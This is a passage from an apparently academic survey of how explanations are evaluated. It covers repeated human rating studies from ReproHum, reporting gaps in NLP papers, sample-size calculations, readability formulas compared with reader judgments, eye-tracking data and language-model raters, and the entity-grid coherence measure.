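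Loakman and Lin carried out the first repeat, with three PhD students as the new raters. They used the same 40 claims, kept the explanations in the same shuffled order and again allowed ties, but they asked only about coverage. They cut the other criteria and a second task from the instructions, and they replaced free entry in the spreadsheet with a menu of the ranks 1 to 3.

Gao and colleagues at Peking University carried out the second repeat. Belz and Thomson (2024) compare the two in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. The table gives the average ranks for coverage, where lower is better.

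| Explanation | Original study | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists' summary | 1.48 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| System also trained to predict verdicts | 1.68 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| Other system | 1.89 | 2.03 | 1.93 |

The first repeat produced the same order as the original, but a random order would match one time in six, because three explanations can be ordered in only six ways. The raters also disagreed, with one of the three PhD students ranking the verdict-predicting system ahead of the journalists (average ranks of 1.55 and 1.68).

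The second repeat ranked the journalists' summary last. Of the three comparisons, only the one between the two systems held up in both repeats. It was the main result on coverage for Atanasova and colleagues, who wanted to show that training a system to predict verdicts improves its explanations. The finding that journalists cover the important points better than either system seemed safer, but it did not hold up both times.

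Agreement between raters was low in both the original study (alpha = 0.26) and the first repeat (alpha = 0.35). Loakman and Lin also compared the average rank of each explanation in the two studies and found a moderate Pearson correlation of 0.54, which is about as high as could be expected with such low agreement. The original alpha was 0.27 on the 40 claims the studies shared. Using this value and the repeat's 0.35, the Spearman-Brown formula gives reliabilities of about 0.53 and 0.62 for the averages of three raters. Two panels with these reliabilities that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at about √(0.53 × 0.62) = 0.57. The calculation is rough because ranks are not ordinary scores, but it suggests that the two panels had much the same idea of coverage and applied it with a lot of error.

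The original figures are also somewhat uncertain. Some of the original annotators ranked about 80 items and others only 39, with gaps. Both repeat teams recalculated the averages from the raw data, and Belz and Thomson report that the two sets of results differed from each other and from the published numbers. Loakman and Lin's recalculated averages differ from the published ones by only 0.01, too little to affect the order. Belz and Thomson's figures for the first repeat also differ slightly from Loakman and Lin's own.

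### What the wider project found

ReproHum needed a way to measure how close repeated scores are. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, borrowed one from the science of measurement. In that field, repeatability is how closely results match under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they match when conditions such as the team or the place change. Belz's example is an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, whose recorded weight ranges from 87.2 to 92 grams. Most of the difference seems to come from a cleaning between weighings.

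The measure is a coefficient of variation, the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average, with a correction for small numbers of studies:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m,

where n is the number of studies, m is the average score and s* is the standard deviation, itself corrected for small samples. The journalists' summary can serve as an example. Belz and Thomson's ranks for it are 1.48, 1.62 and 2.18, or 0.48, 0.62 and 1.18 if the best possible rank counts as 0. Their average is 0.76 and s* is 0.42, which gives a CV* of about 60. Belz and Thomson call values up to about 10 good, values from 10 to about 30 medium and anything higher poor.

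This measure makes scores near the bottom of a scale look unstable. The same spread around an average rank of 2.5 would give a CV* of about 30. It therefore helps to look also at the share of system pairs that stay in the same order when the evaluation is repeated. Belz and Thomson say that this is often what researchers care about most.

The table lists some ReproHum results for readability, informativeness or similar qualities. They come from Belz and Thomson's overview and from *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). Where a study was repeated twice, the last column gives both repeats, and CV* covers all three studies.

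| Quality and text | Raters in original | CV* | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding, simplified medical texts | 98 | 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Clarity, texts generated from data | 60 | 3 | 12 of 15 |
| Fluency, definitions of scientific terms | 2 | 27 | 3 of 3; 3 of 3 |
| Coverage, fact-checking explanations | 3 | 28 | 3 of 3; 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness, meeting summaries | 4 | 56 | 12 of 21; 18 of 21 |
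| Informativeness, summaries in another language | 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |

Across the 2024 repeats, Belz and Thomson saw better results where there were more raters and where the judgment was simpler. Clarity and fluency were easier to judge than informativeness, which required raters to know what was in a long meeting. But in one comparison of fluency, repeats with 96 and 90 raters each confirmed only two of the original four findings, and the second informativeness study repeated almost exactly with only seven raters. It may have helped that this study used best-worst choice while the meeting study used a scale from 1 to 5, but the texts and systems were different too.

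When a rating study is repeated, the systems often rank in the same order even when their scores change. Two teams repeated a study that rated the "readability" of questions and answers for children's stories, and both got the original order. But the best system scored 4.71 out of 5 in the original, 4.52 in one repeat and 3.85 in the other. A readability score of 4.7 therefore means little unless the same people also rated something to compare it with.

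A single repeat can mislead as much as a single study. For the meeting summaries, one repeat's scores correlated with the original at 0.99 and the other's at 0.01. Belz and colleagues describe contradictory repeats as a recurring theme of the project. They note that the team with the odd result may have done nothing wrong, because its raters may have been unusual. Belz and Thomson conclude that researchers should run more than one repeat and standardise their designs and criteria. They also question whether agreement between raters is the right sign of a good experiment, because repeats often confirm a study's findings without reproducing its scores.

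These results may make the field look somewhat better than it is. The original researchers all agreed to take part and supplied detailed information about their experiments. The project could not include studies whose details are lost, and those studies are unlikely to have been the more careful ones.

### What researchers report

Poor documentation is common, and *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* gives it as the reason that human evaluations rarely produce results that others can replicate. Mei and colleagues measured how common it is by checking papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025 for 20 details that a paper could report. They selected papers in which people had evaluated longer machine-written texts, such as summaries, stories and conversations. Five people coded 284 papers by hand, and a language model coded the full collection of 1,891.

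| The paper reports | Share of the 284 papers |
|---|---|
| What the raters judged | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines given to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| A power analysis | 0% |

A power analysis calculates, before a study starts, how many judgments the study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16 of the 20 items, but more than half of the papers reported seven or fewer. They counted any mention of an item as reporting it, so the quality of the reporting is probably worse than these figures suggest. The typical study had three raters and 170 texts.

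The coding itself has a reliability problem. On five papers that they all coded, the three assistants matched the lead researchers' agreed answers on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The paper's sample paragraph, offered as a model of good reporting, gives slightly different figures, 73% and 0.54. At this level of agreement, the share of papers that include guidelines could easily be several points higher or lower than 52%. The coding would need far more error for a practice found in 0% or 10% of papers to actually be common.

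The language model's coding needs more caution. Mei and colleagues used its answers only for questions on which it matched the human coders at least 75% of the time. That excluded the question about guidelines, on which it was right half the time. But percent agreement is a weak test when one answer is rare. The model was right about 90% of the time on whether a paper filtered out bad ratings. Always answering "no" might have been more accurate, since 94% of the hand-coded papers reported no filtering.

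The share of papers on longer texts that include a human evaluation also fell, from 61% in 2023 and 66% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, calculated from Mei and colleagues' counts. The number of papers with one still rose, from 446 to 872, because the field grew quickly. Language models sorted the papers for these counts, and about a fifth of the papers that the team then read by hand did not belong. The 2025 drop is probably too large for sorting errors to explain fully. Half of the hand-coded papers used language models as raters, sometimes for qualities that no person had checked.

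### How many judgments a study needs

The number of judgments depends mainly on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. Suppose readers choose the clearer of two explanations, one from each of two systems. If the systems are equally good, each should win half the time. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real preference of 60% to 40%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent choices required is

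n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. A study needs 47 choices to detect a preference of 70% to 30%, and about 780 to detect one of 55% to 45%. Loakman and Lin's repeat study collected 120 rankings, 40 from each of three raters. If these had been independent choices between two systems, they would have been enough to detect a preference of about 63% or more.

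Choices by the same reader are not independent, so a study needs more choices in total. If each reader makes m choices and those choices correlate at ρ, the researcher should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten choices per reader and a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so the 194 choices become 282 and the researcher needs 29 readers. Steen and Markert's results suggest that the researcher should also spread these choices over many different questions.

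The number of explanations needed to measure agreement has to be calculated separately. The two raters in the example with a kappa of 0.44 rated 100 explanations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.75. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side would take over 800 explanations. If half of the explanations were incoherent and the raters still agreed on 90% of them, about 140 would be enough for the same precision. This is another reason to include damaged texts when checking raters, although their scores should be left out of the comparison between systems.

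Researchers should also publish the exact questions and instructions, who the raters were, the agreement on each criterion and every individual rating. Loakman and Lin could recheck the original averages only because Atanasova and colleagues had kept and shared the raw data. A second panel of raters is a further safeguard, and it need not cost much for a small study. Loakman and Lin paid their three raters £15 each for about 75 minutes' work, or £45 in total.

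## Reading-level formulas and how well they match readers' judgments

Collecting readers' ratings takes time and money, so many researchers use a reading-level formula instead. These formulas combine counts of features such as words, sentences and syllables into a score, often a US school grade. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, searched a database of academic papers for 2025 work that measured readability automatically. They found 337 papers that used formulas and five that prompted a language model to rate the texts.

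### What the formulas count

| Formula | Calculation | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word) | Roughly 0 to 100; higher is easier |
| Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level | 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59 | US grade |
| SMOG | 3.1291 + 1.043 × √(30 × long words / sentences) | US grade |
| Gunning Fog | 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of long words) | Years of education |
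| Dale-Chall | 0.1579 × (percentage of unlisted words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence), plus 3.6365 if more than 5% of words are unlisted | 4.9 or less means grade 4 or below; 10 or more means university graduate |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.0588 × (letters per 100 words) − 0.296 × (sentences per 100 words) − 15.8 | US grade |

Five of the formulas combine sentence length with word length or rarity. SMOG merges the two by counting long words per sentence. Long words have three or more syllables, although Gunning Fog leaves out proper nouns, familiar words and compounds. Unlisted words are those missing from a list of 3,000 that most American fourth-graders know. None of the formulas accounts for word meaning or word order.

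Some formulas exist in several versions. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) gives a later Dale-Chall formula, in which higher scores mean easier text, but pairs it with grade bands from the 1948 version in the table. Anyone comparing Dale-Chall scores from two papers should check which version each used.

### Where the weights came from

The weights in these formulas come from tests of how well people understood particular passages. *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) traces Rudolf Flesch's work to school reading tests for grades 3 to 7, which had 376 passages with eight questions on each. Flesch chose weights that predicted the grade of the children who answered at least 75% of a passage's questions correctly. He used the same tests for Reading Ease in 1948, though he knew they were a poor guide to adult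 reading. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) quotes his remark that data on how easily adults read "would be far better", but that no one had collected them.

In 1975 Kincaid and colleagues reworked Flesch's formula for the US Navy. They gave 531 people at four Navy technical schools a standard reading test and 18 passages from training manuals, then chose new weights that turned Flesch's two counts into a school grade. Dale and Chall based their formula on the school tests, and so did McLaughlin for SMOG, published in 1969. Coleman and Liau based theirs on tests in which readers fill in missing words.

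These histories matter for two reasons. First, a "grade" means different things in different formulas. SMOG, for example, estimates the grade of readers who would answer every question correctly, so it tends to give higher grades than formulas with a lower pass mark. Second, people wrote the test passages and, as Tanprasert and Kauchak point out, the researchers could assume that the passages contained few errors. Short sentences in these passages usually came from writers trying to be clear, but a program can produce short sentences in other ways.

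### The same words with more full stops

Take a text of 100 words, 5 sentences and 150 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is

0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 9.9.

Cutting every sentence in two without changing a word lowers the average sentence length from 20 words to 10 and the grade to 6.0. We can work out the effect on the other formulas by assuming that the text has 450 letters, 10 long words and 12 unlisted words.

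| Formula | 5 sentences | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 59.6 | 69.8 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| SMOG | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Gunning Fog | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Dale-Chall | 6.5 (grades 7–8) | 6.0 (grades 7–8) |
| Coleman-Liau | 9.2 | 7.7 |

Before the sentences are split, the formulas' scores differ by about four grades. Splitting them changes the Flesch-Kincaid and Gunning Fog scores the most and leaves Dale-Chall in the same grade band. Some of the new full stops may help a reader, but others will leave fragments. Shuffling the words within each sentence would make the text nonsense without changing any of these scores.

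The explanations of the blue sky show the same weakness. By a hand count, the plain explanation has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 4.7, the circular one 1.4 and the contradictory one 1.0. The contradictory explanation gets the best (lowest) score because its sentences average fewer than seven words.

Tanprasert and Kauchak tested how much they could improve the reading-level scores of real systems by damaging their output. They took news sentences that five programs had rewritten in simpler English and altered them in six ways, such as inserting a full stop at a random point or replacing the longest word with "the". One program, Dress-Ls, started with a grade of 5.0, slightly worse than another program's 4.8. Inserting a random full stop in one sentence in ten lowered Dress-Ls's grade to 4.5 and put it in first place. Inserting one in every sentence lowered the grade to 1.4, and replacing the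 longest words as well lowered it to 0.2.

BLEU and SARI, two other standard scores that compare the output with simplifications written by people, changed much less. In the most extreme case, BLEU fell from 0.237 to 0.171 and SARI barely changed. A researcher who checked all three scores would get some warning from BLEU, but might well mistake milder damage for an improvement. This can happen without any cheating, because a program that tends to split sentences will get a better reading-level score whether or not the splits help readers.

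### Sixty summaries and their readers

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) ran the most direct test of the formulas on explanatory text in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. They studied plain-language summaries, which explain research papers to people outside the field. Flesch-Kincaid was the most common automatic measure in the 18 papers they reviewed on the subject. They compared eight formulas with crowdworkers' ratings from an earlier study by August and colleagues. The crowdworkers had rated the reading ease of 60 summaries of ten scientific papers from 1 to 5. Experts wrote 20 of the summaries, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the other 40. Cachola and colleagues also had five language models rate the summaries.

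| Measure | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Five language models | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.44 |

Flesch Reading Ease was closer to readers' ratings than Flesch-Kincaid, and Coleman-Liau was closer than the Automated Readability Index. In both pairs, the closer formula relied less on sentence length. Flesch Reading Ease and Flesch-Kincaid use the same measures of sentence length and word length, so only their weights can explain the difference. Relative to word length, Flesch-Kincaid gives sentence length nearly three times as much weight as Flesch Reading Ease does. The Automated Readability Index and Coleman-Liau both combine sentence length with letters per word. An extra word per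 sentence adds half a grade to the Automated Readability Index, but less than a tenth of a grade to Coleman-Liau when sentences are about 20 words long.

These figures are rough because they come from only 60 summaries. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.37 runs from about 0.13 to 0.57, and six summaries of the same paper are not fully independent. About two-thirds of the individual ratings were 4 or 5, and such a narrow range tends to lower every correlation.

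The language models' advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of them, was clearly better than Flesch-Kincaid, but its lead over Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau was not statistically significant. The results also depended on the prompt. Cachola and colleagues tried three, and the table gives the results for the one they judged best. When they added guidelines on science communication to the prompt, the correlation for one model, Gemma, dropped from 0.54 to 0.33, below those of the two best formulas. With the simplest prompt, the models sometimes tried to calculate a Flesch-Kincaid grade instead of judging the text, so the chosen prompt included an instruction not to.

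### An easy summary with a hard score

One expert-written summary describes a device that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome by measuring chemicals in a patient's breath. Readers found it fairly easy, rating it 4.05 out of 5 on average, and all five language models gave it 4 or 4.5. Most of the formulas rated it as harder. Flesch-Kincaid gave it a grade level of 13.9, Coleman-Liau 12.7 and Gunning Fog 18.6, which is beyond a university degree. Its Dale-Chall score was 11.3, the level of a university graduate. Of the eight formulas, only Flesch Reading Ease and Spache, which is meant for young children's books, placed it at school level.

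The disease's name is long and contains rare words, which raises every score. But the summary immediately defines it as "a very serious lung disease" and later explains why the researchers wanted a new test, so a reader who has never heard of the syndrome can follow the rest. The formulas don't measure whether a term is defined. By a hand count, the five words of the definition raise the Flesch-Kincaid grade of the opening sentence from about 15 to about 17 because they make it longer, so deleting them would improve the score.

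Formulas can also score a hard text as easy. Cachola and colleagues found a medical abstract about glycochenodeoxycholic acid with a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 10, although Llama rated its readability 1 out of 5. The abstract never explains what the acid is, but it shortens the name to "GCDC", which the formula counts as a short word.

The problem affects whole collections of texts. Cachola and colleagues compared ten collections and found an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11.5 for abstracts of computer-science papers, which are written for experts, and about 15 for both press releases and science news. Only one collection, written for children, had a lower grade than the computer-science abstracts. Llama rated the same abstracts the hardest of the ten. These collections had no reader ratings, but Llama's order is much more believable given the intended audiences.

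Cachola and colleagues give two reasons for such failures. First, the designers of most formulas wanted to match a text to a level of schooling, whereas a plain-language summary should give an adult the main idea of unfamiliar research. Second, even with an agreed definition of readability, counts of syllables and words leave out important factors, such as how much background the reader needs.

### The reasons readers give

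Belem and colleagues studied what people say makes a text hard. They used GPT-4's answers to "why" questions, written for the ELI-Why study. Annotators had judged each answer to be at elementary, high-school or graduate level and had written down their reasons. Two of the researchers sorted the reasons for 90 question-and-answer pairs, 30 from each level, into five categories.

| Reason | What it covers | Do formulas count it? |
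|---|---|---|
| Wording | Scientific terms, abbreviations, difficult synonyms | Partly, as long or unlisted words |
| Sentence structure | Sentence length, number of ideas | Length only |
| Examples | Everyday cases and analogies | No |
| Depth | How much detail the answer gives | No |
| Curriculum | When students usually meet the topic | No |

Wording was the most common reason annotators gave for the level they chose, so the formulas do measure something that readers care about. Annotators mentioned examples mostly when they placed an answer at elementary level. One wrote that the examples were what "you'd say to a toddler". Annotators mentioned the curriculum much more often for high-school and graduate answers, for instance because a concept would come up in university chemistry, and shorter words would not change that judgment.

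The two researchers agreed closely on how to sort the annotators' reasons. But they based their categories on the instructions the annotators had received, and those instructions may have prompted them to mention these factors. One annotator's entire reason was "Wording Terminology, Sentence Structure, Details and depth". The study is good evidence that readers consider more than the formulas measure, but weaker evidence of how often each reason matters.

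### More than twenty measures on five collections

Belem and colleagues also compared 23 measures on five collections of English texts. The table shows some of the Kendall correlations, with signs set so that a positive value always means the measure tended to score harder texts as harder.

| Measure | Science summaries | Book and web excerpts | GPT-4 answers | Human-curated answers | School science |
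|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Average sentence length | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Number of difficult words | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| SMOG | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
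| Trained "readability" model | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Trained "professionalism" model | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3, choosing one of three levels | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3, scoring from 1 to 100 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Simple counts often did as well as the formulas. Counting difficult words beat all the formulas on the excerpts and the school texts. On GPT-4's answers, even the total number of words beat every formula, because GPT-4 wrote longer answers for more advanced readers. That would not hold for a system that kept its answers to a fixed length.

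Model raters did best overall. Belem and colleagues ranked the measures on each collection of texts and averaged the ranks. The three ways of prompting Llama had average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2, compared with 8.6 for the count of difficult words and 11.0 for the best formula. However, Llama's scores were sometimes coarse. On the school texts, 81% of its scores on a scale of 1 to 100 were one of three numbers, so different texts often got the same score.

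A smaller model trained specifically to score "readability" had the worst average rank, 21.0. Its developers' definition of readability included clarity, coherence and grammar as well as vocabulary. Belem and colleagues suspect that nearly all the test texts were clear and grammatical, so the model kept giving them the same score. A sister model trained to score "professionalism" came fourth, although its name makes it seem the less relevant of the two. It estimates how much expertise a text demands, which is closer to what the labels recorded.

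The study uses four kinds of label and describes them all as human judgments. GPT-4's answers are labeled by a majority vote of three annotators. The excerpts have Bradley-Terry scores, calculated from about 111,000 choices between pairs of texts. The science summaries are labeled with the level the writer was aiming at, and the school texts with their curriculum grade. A high correlation with these last two kinds of label shows that a measure can recover the intended level, which is useful but doesn't prove that readers at that level found the text easy.

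The science summaries come from the same earlier research as those in Cachola and colleagues' study, and as in that study, the formulas that relied less on sentence length did better. If anything, the easier summaries had longer sentences. On the school texts, where sentences get longer as the grades rise, Flesch-Kincaid did better than both Coleman-Liau and Dale-Chall. The best formula therefore depends on how the easy and hard texts in a collection differ, which a researcher won't know for a new set of explanations without asking some readers.

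### Choosing between two versions of a text

Someone improving an explanation usually has two versions with the same content and wants to know which is easier to read. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested this with 162 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, each in its original form and in a version that language teachers had simplified. They tracked the eye movements of 638 adults, including 360 native English speakers. On average, 106 people read each version of a paragraph.

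The team recorded how long readers looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often they jumped back. For each paragraph and each sentence, the team calculated how much easier the simplified version was to read and how much its readability score had improved, then correlated the two changes.

The formulas correlated weakly with reading behaviour, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant. Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau were again the best formulas, probably because both correlate strongly with word length. Two commercial systems used in education did especially badly. Six language models, including GPT-5, also predicted reading behaviour poorly, although they had predicted readers' ratings well. The best predictor overall was surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is given the words before it, calculated with a small language model.

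The formulas did better when the team compared texts with different content. Part of a formula's apparent accuracy therefore comes from differences in topic. An article about monetary policy contains longer words than one about a lost dog, and its subject may make it harder to read in ways that editing can't fix.

Eye movements are an imperfect standard. Readers may linger because they are interested, and the simplified versions saved native speakers only 12 milliseconds per word. Earlier studies of adult native speakers found that such gains in reading ease brought almost no gain in comprehension. The eye-movement study also used only news articles. Still, it gives the formulas little support, and it is the closest match to how researchers use them to compare two versions of an explanation.

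### The case for formulas

Formulas need little computing power, and their results are easy to trace. Free software can score thousands of explanations in seconds on an ordinary computer, whereas Grossman and Chen needed three specialised processors to run the largest models they tested. If a formula's grade rises from 8 to 11, anyone can check whether the sentences or the words got longer. A language model can generate reasons for its score, but those reasons may not be what produced it.

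Formulas are also repeatable if researchers use the same software, since programs count syllables and sentences differently. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, happened to score the same 567 texts twice with one language model, on different hardware. They had turned off random sampling, but with a prompt that included an example of each level, 23% of the model's answers differed between the two runs. The correlation between its answers and the correct levels shifted by 0.12. They think tiny numerical differences built up as the model reasoned, although they could not rule out an unrecorded change to the prompt.

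Formulas are sometimes quite accurate. On the human-curated answers in Belem and colleagues' study, Flesch-Kincaid reached 0.58 and SMOG 0.59, though Llama did better at 0.73. These answers differ a great deal in style, so a formula can separate them easily. In one set about the shape of DNA, for example, the graduate answer reads like a research abstract and the elementary one like a forum post.

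High correlations can be misleading. Thieffry and Martinc report that average sentence length alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the grade level of articles from Newsela, a company that publishes news rewritten for different school grades. Their best language model reached 0.79. But Newsela's editors shorten sentences when they rewrite an article for a lower grade, so the 0.95 largely reflects their editing. On OneStopEnglish, another collection of rewritten articles, sentence length reached only 0.60, though it still did better than the language model, at 0.51, and the four formulas Thieffry and Martinc tested.

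Grossman and Chen provide a better defence of the formulas. They tested formulas and ten language models on 14 collections in six languages. When given a simple prompt for a score, the recommended model beat the best formula on only six of the 14. However, they chose the formula for each collection after seeing which did best, which a researcher without reader ratings could not do.

They then improved the prompts by describing each level of difficulty where a description existed. They also averaged over the numbers the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. Finally, they combined the model's score with the formula's:

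combined score = c × model + (1 − c) × formula.

Both scores are in standard units, and c is the model's reported confidence in its own rating, from 0.1 to 0.9. A confidence of 8 out of 9 makes c 0.8, so the formula counts for a fifth of the result. The combination beat the best formula on all 14 collections, clearly on 12. Most of the gain came from the better prompting. Adding the formula to the improved model score raised the average result by only 0.027.

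Language models and readability formulas can also give opposite results. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, scored the abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Average Flesch Reading Ease fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024, meaning the abstracts became harder to read, and 14 other formulas showed the same trend. Six language models rated the abstracts as about equally readable until 2022 and more readable after that, when AI writing assistants became common. The models' ratings may reflect better explanations, which the formulas miss, or only a bias toward the smooth style of text written with AI. Rangarajan and Krishnan did not ask readers to rate the abstracts, so their results can't settle which is right.

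### Outside English

The weights in the standard formulas are based on English, and other languages build words and sentences differently. The English phrase "lung disease" has two words and three syllables. The German equivalent, "Lungenkrankheit", is one word with four syllables, so a formula that counts syllables per word would treat it as much harder. Slovene, which Thieffry and Martinc studied, changes word endings to show each word's role in a sentence. They cite earlier work which found that English formulas give invalid grades for Slovene, although some can still separate easier kinds of text from harder ones.

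On Slovene schoolbooks for 13 grades, the formulas' scores correlated with grade at between 0.35 and 0.44, while a small language model with one example for each grade reached 0.75. Average sentence length was the best simple measure on all three English collections but the worst on the Slovene books, with a correlation of 0.34.

Grossman and Chen found better results in some other languages. They used formulas with weights adapted to French and Russian, and one designed for Arabic. For Hindi and Greek, they used LIX, which combines sentence length with the share of long words. The best formula's correlation with people's ratings of single sentences was 0.74 in French, 0.64 in Russian, 0.63 in Hindi and 0.60 in Arabic. On longer passages, it was only 0.37 for Greek history textbooks and 0.16 for Greek language textbooks.

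A language model does not always do better in these cases. With the simple prompt, its correlation on Russian sentences was only 0.39. Describing the difficulty levels in the prompt raised the model's correlations by 0.18 to 0.34 in French, Hindi, Arabic and Russian. In English, it raised the correlation by 0.03 on one collection and lowered it by 0.03 and 0.06 on two others. Combining the model's score from the more detailed prompt with the formula gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 in the first four languages. On the Greek textbooks, the combination reached only 0.57 and 0.43, so neither tool is reliable there yet.

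### Where formulas are still useful

The American Medical Association recommends a reading level for patient materials, and some US states have readability rules for insurance policies. Where a rule names a formula, compliance has to be checked with that formula, but a passing score doesn't show that patients or customers will understand the document.

Formulas can also help sort a large collection before people read it. If most of a system's explanations score near grade 8 and a few score near grade 18, the high-scoring ones are worth checking by hand. Screening by score would wrongly flag the lung-disease summary and miss the abstract about GCDC, so it can save work but can't confirm that a text is readable.

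For plain-language summaries, Cachola and colleagues recommend replacing Flesch-Kincaid with Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, used alongside language models. This is sensible for explanations of science to adults, especially since the eye-tracking study also supported those two formulas. It is less suitable for school materials, where Flesch-Kincaid did better in Belem and colleagues' comparison.

Tanprasert and Kauchak suggest reporting average sentence length and syllables per word directly. These measures describe how a system writes without implying that its readers understood more, and they also show why a grade fell. If a new version of a system has a lower Flesch-Kincaid grade, multiplying the drop in average sentence length by 0.39 gives the part due to shorter sentences. In the 100-word example, shorter sentences account for the entire drop of 3.9 grades.

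## Measuring coherence

Reading-level formulas don't account for sentence order or contradictions, so the contradictory answer about the sky got a better grade than the plain one. Coherence measures should detect such faults, but researchers use "coherence" to mean three different things: that neighbouring sentences connect, that the whole text follows a sensible order, and that no statement contradicts another statement or the answer.

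A text can have some of these without the others. The contradictory answer stays on topic and moves from sunlight to the colour of the sky in a reasonable order, but two of its sentences contradict each other. In "Sunlight passes through the air. The air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen is an ingredient of fertiliser", each sentence is linked to the next and there is no contradiction, but the text never mentions the colour of the sky.

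The textbook chapter *Discourse Coherence* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes several ways in which neighbouring sentences can connect. They can stay with the same people or things, share a topic and its vocabulary, or stand in a relation such as action and reason. After we read that Jane took a train from Paris to Istanbul, "She had to attend a conference" gives her reason, whereas "She likes spinach" leaves us looking for a link. Explanations consist largely of reasons, so this kind of connection matters most for them, but it is also the hardest to compute. Counting words such as "because" would miss many relations. In the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of texts annotated with these relations, about 16,000 of the 34,000 relations have no connecting word. The two oldest automatic measures therefore track things that are easier to count.

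### The entity grid

*Modeling Local Coherence* (Barzilay and Lapata, 2008) introduced a measure based on how people and things recur in a text. It represents the text as an entity grid, with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing. A cell contains S if the person or thing is the subject of the sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has another role, and a dash if it is absent. Different names for the same thing share a column.

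Take the explanation "Sunlight enters the air. The air scatters blue light. The blue light reaches our eyes."

| Sentence | Sunlight | Air | Blue light | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – | – |
| 2 | – | S | O | – |
| 3 | – | – | S | O |

The next step is to read down each column and count the transitions from one sentence to the next. In the "air" column, the first transition is from object to subject, written [O S], and the second is from subject to absent, written [S –]. The four columns have two transitions each, for a total of eight. Reordering the sentences changes how often each type of transition occurs.

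| Transition | Original order | Last two sentences swapped | All three reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| [O S] | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| [S O] | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| [S –] | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| [O –] | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| [– S] | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| [– O] | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| [– –] | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the original order, the air and the blue light each appear at the end of one sentence and the start of the next. The other two orders lose this pattern, and swapping the last two sentences also separates the two mentions of the air.

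Dividing each count by the total gives a probability, here 2/8 = 0.25 for [O S]. Barzilay and Lapata's own example, a six-sentence text about the antitrust case against Microsoft, has 15 columns and 75 transitions. Six of these are [S –], which gives a probability of 0.08. *Coherence Modeling of Asynchronous Conversations* (2018) explains that four possible cell values allow 16 kinds of transition, so 16 probabilities describe a text of any length.

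To turn these probabilities into a score, a program has to learn which ones are typical of coherent writing, usually by comparing original documents with shuffled copies. It can then rank new texts. Barzilay and Lapata report that their rankings improved on earlier methods at choosing a sentence order and at matching people's judgments of the coherence of machine-written summaries.

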